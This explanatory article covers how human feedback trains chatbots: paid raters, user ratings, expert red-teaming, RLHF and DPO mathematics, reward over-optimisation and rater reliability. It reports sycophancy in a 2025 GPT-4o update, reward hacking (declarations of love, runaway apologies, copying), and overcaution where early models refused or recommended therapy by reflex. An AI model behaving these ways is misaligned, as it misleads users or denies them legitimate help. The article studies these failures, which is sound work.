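# Human feedback in training chatbots: paid raters, users' ratings and expert red-teaming

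## What is human feedback, and who gives it?

Human feedback is any human judgement of a chatbot's answers that a developer uses to train or correct the model behind it. It ranges from a click on a thumbs-down button to a chemist's written report. When OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it credited feedback from ChatGPT users and early feedback from over 50 experts in fields including AI safety and security. The announcement did not mention the people OpenAI pays to write example answers and rank the answers its models produce. Yet according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI's main method of shaping GPT-4's behaviour after its initial training relied on their work. Paid raters, ordinary users and domain experts (specialists who judge or test a model in their own field) notice different things and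 make different mistakes.

### How a chatbot is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer has a neural network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but may respond to a question with another question, because on many web pages one question follows another. Outside experts who tried to test GPT-4's base version found it hard to work with, and OpenAI's safety analysis focuses on versions that had further training.

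Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. In the same post, OpenAI pointed out a flaw in imitation. The ideal answer depends on what information the model has, but people write the examples based on what they themselves know. If enough examples include dates that the model has no record of, it learns to supply a date even when it has none.

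In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use its predictions in place of human ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

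OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some idea of what the later training changes. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so its exam knowledge seems to come mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. However, the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and this match was much poorer after the later training.

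Human judgements are not the only reward signal, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how large a share they make up. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a score from GPT-4 itself, which graded answers against a rubric (a list of criteria) written by people. By 2025 the company was weighing whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they fitted its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. By then, some of the example answers for fine-tuning also came from existing models. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) combined newer supervision techniques with "traditional methods" such as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

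### Why people have to judge

A developer can score some answers automatically, for example by checking whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. But nobody has a formula for judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or whether a twelve-year-old can follow an explanation of compound interest.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of defining success with a robot learning to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the aim will often lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the engineer wanted. The engineer could instead demonstrate the task, but only if a person can perform the behaviour, which rules out robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's. People who can't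 define or demonstrate a good result can often still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores.

There is some direct evidence that human feedback works better than an automatic substitute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared versions of a language model trained to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. One version learned from the scores of a classifier trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Another learned from 5,000 choices in which a person picked the best of four continuations. Paid raters preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of cases. That is a fair margin, though a classifier trained on product reviews is not a very strong baseline for fiction.

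Raters can also reward something other than the quality researchers want. Ziegler and colleagues went on to train a model on 60,000 human judgements to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and it learned to copy. In its news summaries, 98% of the sentences came whole from the article. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of news cases and 96% of Reddit cases. This was partly because raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none against copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But they did not think accuracy explained why raters preferred the copies to the human-written summaries. They thought many raters were mainly checking for copying, because it is quick to check, rather than judging the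 quality the researchers had in mind.

The method is older than chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. They also found that people had to keep judging throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language, using GPT-2 and raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model called InstructGPT to follow all kinds of written instructions. That November it released a sibling model, ChatGPT, free to the public, saying it did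 so partly to get users' feedback. Users could report bad answers through the interface, which now has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a contest offered up to $500 in credit for the most useful reports.

### Three groups of judges

OpenAI variously calls its paid raters trainers, labelers and contractors. They work from written instructions, which the developer can use to shape the model's behaviour. To make GPT-4 refuse a class of requests, for example, OpenAI told its raters to reward such refusals. This works only for cases the instructions cover, and OpenAI traced some of GPT-4's undesired behaviour after RLHF to cases they had not covered properly.

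Users rate answers without instructions. They know what they meant by a question, which a paid rater has to guess, but a click conveys little about why an answer failed. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who rates an answer allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even after opting out of training in general. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also stores the whole conversation behind a rating, according to its *Is my data used for model training*.

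Domain experts can judge things that most raters and users cannot, such as whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work. Much of their work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find and correct the fault. They are a tiny group compared with the public that goes on to use the model. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies report on their safety practices, OpenAI listed more than 100 external red teamers for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Between them they spoke 45 languages. In a safety update, OpenAI put the number of external experts at more than 70. The two figures may count different sets of people.

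| | Who they are | What they see | What they produce | How much of it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | People hired to judge answers under written guidelines | A prompt with several answers to it | Comparisons and rankings; also example answers | 5,000 to 60,000 judgements per task in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments; OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data | Shortcuts, such as favouring long answers or features that are quick to check |
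| Users | Anyone who uses the product | Their own conversation, sometimes with two answers side by side | Reactions: a thumb, a report of an error, a choice between answers | A continuing stream, but only from those who choose to respond | A leaning towards agreeable answers |
| Domain experts | Specialists in fields such as chemistry, law or cybersecurity | Early versions of the model, which they probe with prompts of their own | Written findings and recommendations; also test prompts | Over 50 people for GPT-4, and more than 70 or more than 100 for GPT-4o | Narrow coverage, since their backgrounds steer what they look for |

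OpenAI has acknowledged weaknesses in the feedback it collected. Its launch post for ChatGPT blamed the model's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. OpenAI also wrote that most of the experts who tested GPT-4 had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

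In practice, developers combine feedback from these groups before training a model on it. OpenAI trained GPT-4's reward models on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, together with further labelled comparisons. The flagged answers were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). OpenAI also used prompts written by red teamers and prompts from users who had consented to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A single correction may therefore start with a user and pass through a paid rater, which makes it hard to attribute to one group.

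### Training, measuring and deciding on a release

Developers use human judgements in three ways that are easy to confuse. They use them to train a model, which changes it, and to measure how good the model is, which does not. They may then use those measurements to help decide whether to release the model, though that decision also depends on how much weight they give to conflicting evidence.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used human feedback to measure how it compared with GPT-3.5. The company had both models answer 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to its service for software developers, then asked paid raters which answer the user would have wanted. OpenAI shuffled the order of the answers, and the raters did not know which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. Even with these precautions, the test largely checks whether training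 achieved its aim, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 against a reward model that predicts the average rater's preference. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, since a good result shows that the model fits their judgements but not whether those judgements capture what anyone cares about.

Developers can also use reports of errors for both training and testing. OpenAI trained on answers that users had flagged as untrue, and it also reviewed real-world answers flagged as not factual and built a test from them. It reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world. The overlap between training and testing is less worrying here because a reviewer can check a flagged claim against outside evidence, which isn't possible for a judgment that an answer was pleasant to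 read.

A thumbs-up can serve all three purposes, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The standard measures in such tests included thumbs, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or sound judgement) that might have supported their concern, and it released the update because of the users' response.

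The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that several changes in the update had combined to cause the fault, and that user feedback had probably amplified it. Because users' approval was part of both the training target and the test, the model was likely to test well. An independent measure might have caught the fault before launch. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if testers' impressions are poor, even when the A/B results look good.

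## How does a human judgement change what a chatbot says?

In RLHF, developers adjust a chatbot using the scores of a reward model rather than individual ratings. Researchers call the chatbot in training the "policy", a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Fairly simple mathematics shows how a mild preference among raters can become something the chatbot does almost every time.

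### Turning judgements into a score

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the chatbot after supervised fine-tuning. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with people's choices, they generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

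P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a comparison, and the developer adjusts it to reduce a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the answer the rater chose already scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the two scores little. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and training changes them much more.

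Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 prefer A. No pair of scores can agree with all 100 judgements, but the total loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

From this procedure, the reward model learns only the gaps between answers' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of its predictions, and a comparison between two bad answers doesn't show that both are bad. The gap of 0.405 would also be the same whether all 100 raters were nearly undecided or 60 strongly preferred one answer and 40 strongly preferred the other.

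A thumbs-up comes without a second answer to compare, so developers treat it as a yes-or-no label and train a classifier. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart reactions people leave on its chatbot's messages. Their model outputs p, the probability that an answer will receive a heart. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is −log p for an answer that received one and −log(1 − p) for an answer that did not. Only about 0.1% of messages had a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of which had one. The other 90% are hard to interpret, because an answer gets the same label whether the user disliked it or found it useful and closed the app.

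### Turning the score into behaviour

Training the policy only to maximise its score can produce nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues did this with their classifier for favourable reviews, the model's story continuations degenerated into strings of words such as "instantly easily easily easily". The score was a useful guide only for text that resembled ordinary writing.

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

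average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. To calculate it, one divides the new probability of each answer the policy now gives by its old probability, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

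The developer subtracts the penalty from each answer's score, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the result to adjust the policy in small steps. Stiennon and colleagues ran this loop for a million summaries. For their larger model, the process took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 specialised chips running for a day.

If training worked perfectly, it would end at a policy with a simple form:

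new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", since the developer still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the reward gap is the 0.405 from the example above. With β = 1, the odds of A against B become exp(0.405), or 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives A 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, dividing by β makes the gap ten times larger. The odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time and users hardly ever see B, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred it.

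| β | How often the policy gives A, if it started at 50% | How often the policy gives A, if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so these percentages indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect. The effect occurs because the objective includes the average score but no reward for reflecting a division of opinion. A developer who wanted the chatbot to give B to 40% of people would need another way to specify that.

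The right-hand column shows that the starting model matters as well. The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model already gave an answer, so feedback mostly makes existing behaviour more or less common. An answer that the starting model would practically never give remains rare unless its score is extremely high. The same formula can predict whether a bad habit will become more common, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies it to flattery.

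### Combining several scores

Developers usually want more than one thing from a chatbot, so they train several reward models and give each a weight. Changing the weights can change which answer wins, even when every score stays the same. For example, a user might ask what the chatbot thinks of a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for how much users will like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and liking has a weight of 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.57 to 0.44. If the developer raises the weight on liking to 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.59.

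Han and colleagues tested this kind of change at Meta. They used three reward models: a helpfulness model and a safety model, both built from paid raters' comparisons, and the classifier that predicted hearts. They trained three versions of a chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and the weights determined how much each set counted in training. This differs from the example above, which adds up the scores for each answer.

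As the weight on hearts rose, the predicted number of hearts rose and the helpfulness score fell further. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions that had learned from hearts. This was partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the classifier scored refusals lower. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, and they relied on the safety model to counteract the effect. Too much weight on hearts also led the chatbot to end messages with declarations of love. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a feature that is associated with good ratings but does not make the response better.

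Han and colleagues thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. That was their own judgement, because no one can tell from ratings alone how much a heart is worth compared with a safety violation.

### Methods that skip a step

Reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable, and developers have two common ways to avoid it. One is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The chatbot drafts N answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer.

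Best-of-N also amplifies mild preferences. In the example with A and B, the user sees B only if every draft is B. With four drafts that happens one time in 16, so A appears 94% of the time. A would appear just as often if only 51 of the 100 raters had preferred it, because the size of the gap makes no difference. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N reweights the starting model's answers towards higher scores, much as the exponential formula does, and that a larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β. The drawback is that the model must write N drafts for every reply. Developers can instead generate the extra drafts during training, as Han and colleagues did when they drew four answers to each prompt and trained their model on the best one.

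The other way is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can turn the ideal solution around. If the policy's probabilities depend on the scores, then one can work out the scores from the probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for that prompt

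The constant is hard to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β × log(new / starting probability of chosen) − β × log(new / starting probability of rejected))

A developer can now train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons, without having it write new answers during training. Each comparison makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger effect when the chatbot currently ranks the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarising and at answering single questions.

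DPO is simpler but has the same ideal solution. Training it on the 100 raters' comparisons, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, will also push the probability of A towards 98%.

DPO still needs pairs of answers, but Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, can use single ratings. It makes answers that people marked as good more likely than they were in the starting model, and answers marked as bad less likely. According to *KTO* (2024), the method matched or beat DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, even with only one good example for every ten bad ones. It therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which are often lopsided.

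### Evidence that the method works

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, published by OpenAI in 2020, is still a useful test of the full training procedure because they compared the procedure with simple imitation. They used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, and after filtering they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Hired raters compared summaries of the same post, some by the posters and some by various models, and the researchers published 64,832 of these comparisons. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used PPO to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

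Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. They gave the larger policy's summaries 7 out of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of an imitation model of the same size. The larger policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of its size trained on news summaries, though neither policy had trained on any.

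Length explains some of the improvement. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When the researchers adjusted for length, the preference for the policies' summaries over the Reddit posters' own summaries dropped by about 5 percentage points, though raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend a similar effort writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore showed that learning from comparisons beats imitating what Reddit users happened to write, but it did not test whether it beats imitating carefully written examples that cost as much.

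### When a higher score means a worse answer

The same researchers tested what happens when training goes too far. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a range of values for β, and asked raters to compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

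Locating the turning point precisely would take far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

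The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold score under each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

- for best-of-N, the gold score is d × (a − b × d);
- for reinforcement learning, the gold score is d × (a − b × log d).

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how quickly answers improve at first, and b how quickly further optimisation undoes the improvement. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at a distance of a/(2b), and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had.

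One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten drafts, the one that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 drafts, the highest-scoring was an answer about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000 drafts, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for individual questions vary unevenly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

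Random error in the proxy can explain part of the pattern. Suppose that the proxy's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. On average, about half of a high-scoring answer's lead is then error, so each extra point of score adds only half a point of quality. This would slow the rise in quality but would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation takes the policy away from the kinds of answers on which the proxy trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

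Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy improved less, because it started from a higher level, but it did not over-optimise more than the smaller one.

Less encouragingly, they found that the KL penalty made no difference to the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only stopped the policy from moving further away, much as ending the training early would have done. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a KL penalty can limit the damage from a poor reward model without making the reward model's scores more accurate.

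The experiment used the gold model in place of people, so it measured only how far a proxy strays from the judgements it learned from. People's judgements can also be wrong, for example when a rater picks an answer that merely looks good. Gao and colleagues named this omission as the main limitation of their work. Their curves could therefore understate the problem.

### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues could say only that more comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. In their theory, the largest real improvement that a developer can get grows in proportion to

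√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is larger than log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks making answers worse. A developer with more comparisons can therefore optimise harder, but only slightly.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They used best-of-N with up to 8,192 drafts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well, but tests on the larger ones favoured √log M. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the judgements.

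Under this rule, returns diminish steeply. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. However, Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgements or on a model that changes during training. They used a fixed model and selected or reweighted its answers.

Developers can also keep the reward model up to date with fresh judgements, as Christiano and colleagues had to do for their Pong player. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a developer divides the training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

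New human judgements cost money, so some researchers have tried to adapt the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. The paper proposes feeding the policy's internal activity into the reward model during training, so that the scores adjust as the policy changes and a fixed pattern is harder to exploit.

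Other methods lower the scores of answers unlike those in the training data, or cap scores so that no single feature can earn an unlimited reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that developers need to combine such measures. Optimising less does not make an unreliable score reliable, and a reshaped score can still fail if the chatbot is optimised heavily enough against it. The survey also finds that DPO and similar methods are vulnerable to over-optimisation, even though they have no separate reward model.

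Developers cannot use any of these methods to tell whether a particular chatbot has passed its peak, because the reward model's score may still be rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the finished system against human judgements not used in its training, and with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

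## Who are the paid raters, and how reliable are they?

If raters share a blind spot, a reward model trained on their judgements will probably share it too. Outsiders have limited information about who the raters are. OpenAI described them in some detail for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's 2022 predecessor, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, found no further information for GPT-4 and later work. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments several years old, and most of what outsiders know about today's raters comes from the press.

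### InstructGPT's forty contractors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, do what its users asked. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, using a screening test that favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. Applicants flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average mark of 6, but made the final choice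 subjectively.

The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. The researchers said these two were what they really cared about. Even in evaluation, raters could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. The researchers put helpfulness first in training because the alternative meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, which they left for later work. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when asked for toxic text it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

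The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of these prompts, since customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers discarded ties. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the details of its training examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

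Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's own researchers had agreed about 73% of the time when they compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues' study. If there are no ties and each rater independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. On this simple model, about one judgement in six goes against what most raters would have chosen. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so they usually had no second judgement to reveal such cases.

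The researchers hired a second group of raters to test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the first. The new raters had neither taken the screening test nor produced any training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than individual quirks. But the new raters came from the same suppliers as the original ones, so their preferences are only weak evidence of what customers would have preferred.

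Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

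Much of the improvement may have come from training the model to recognise an instruction and carry it out, so the small model did not necessarily have more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story prompts, while the largest InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog.

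### Helpful and harmless

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held open-ended conversations with a model, choosing one of two replies at each turn and continuing from it. The researchers mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They found most of the raters on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks, each for a fee. They selected people who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, not people who agreed with the researchers' own judgments, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

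The researchers collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Training then treated that reply as the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

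Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because the reply that helps a bank robber more is also the more harmful one. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could handle both, and larger ones did better. Chatbots trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained on the mixture.

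Many early versions of the chatbot trained on the mixed data gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they had collected the data. A flat refusal scores well on harmlessness and is easy to learn. Raters had always picked the more harmful reply, which steered their conversations away from examples of better replies, such as ones that might explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have raters choose the better reply.

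Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh judgements helped. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and chatbot roughly once a week and gave raters the new versions to talk to. They then trained two chatbots on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, one with only first-round data and the other with an even mixture of early and later data. Raters preferred the second chatbot, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Better judging may have contributed, since the pool of raters changed during the project and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved.

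Newer data also became harder to learn from, because the two replies a rater compares differ less in quality as both improve. The final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy for replies from the earliest model, but only 67% for replies from the continually updated ones.

### Agreement and accuracy

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, though the researchers suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they checked were a poor sample. This figure isn't directly comparable with the higher one for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues measured how often raters agreed with one another.

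Developers commonly use agreement to select raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes screening people by how often they agree with one another and with experts, and notes that agreement may remain low afterwards. Bai and colleagues had raters review one another's conversations and found that those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who kept only the highest scorers might therefore end up with people who stick to easy questions.

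Even if raters agreed closely, they could all be making the same mistake. Anthropic's raters, for example, often preferred replies with broken web links, although the researchers had told them to reward only honest replies and a link takes seconds to check.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this kind of mistake more systematically. They had one group of raters score 900 answers for overall quality while another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less. Training a chatbot on the overall score would therefore reward accuracy only weakly.

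They then told several models to write either cautiously or assertively, and compared the factual errors that raters reported with those that the researchers found in a sample of the answers. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| How the model was told to write | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
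| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

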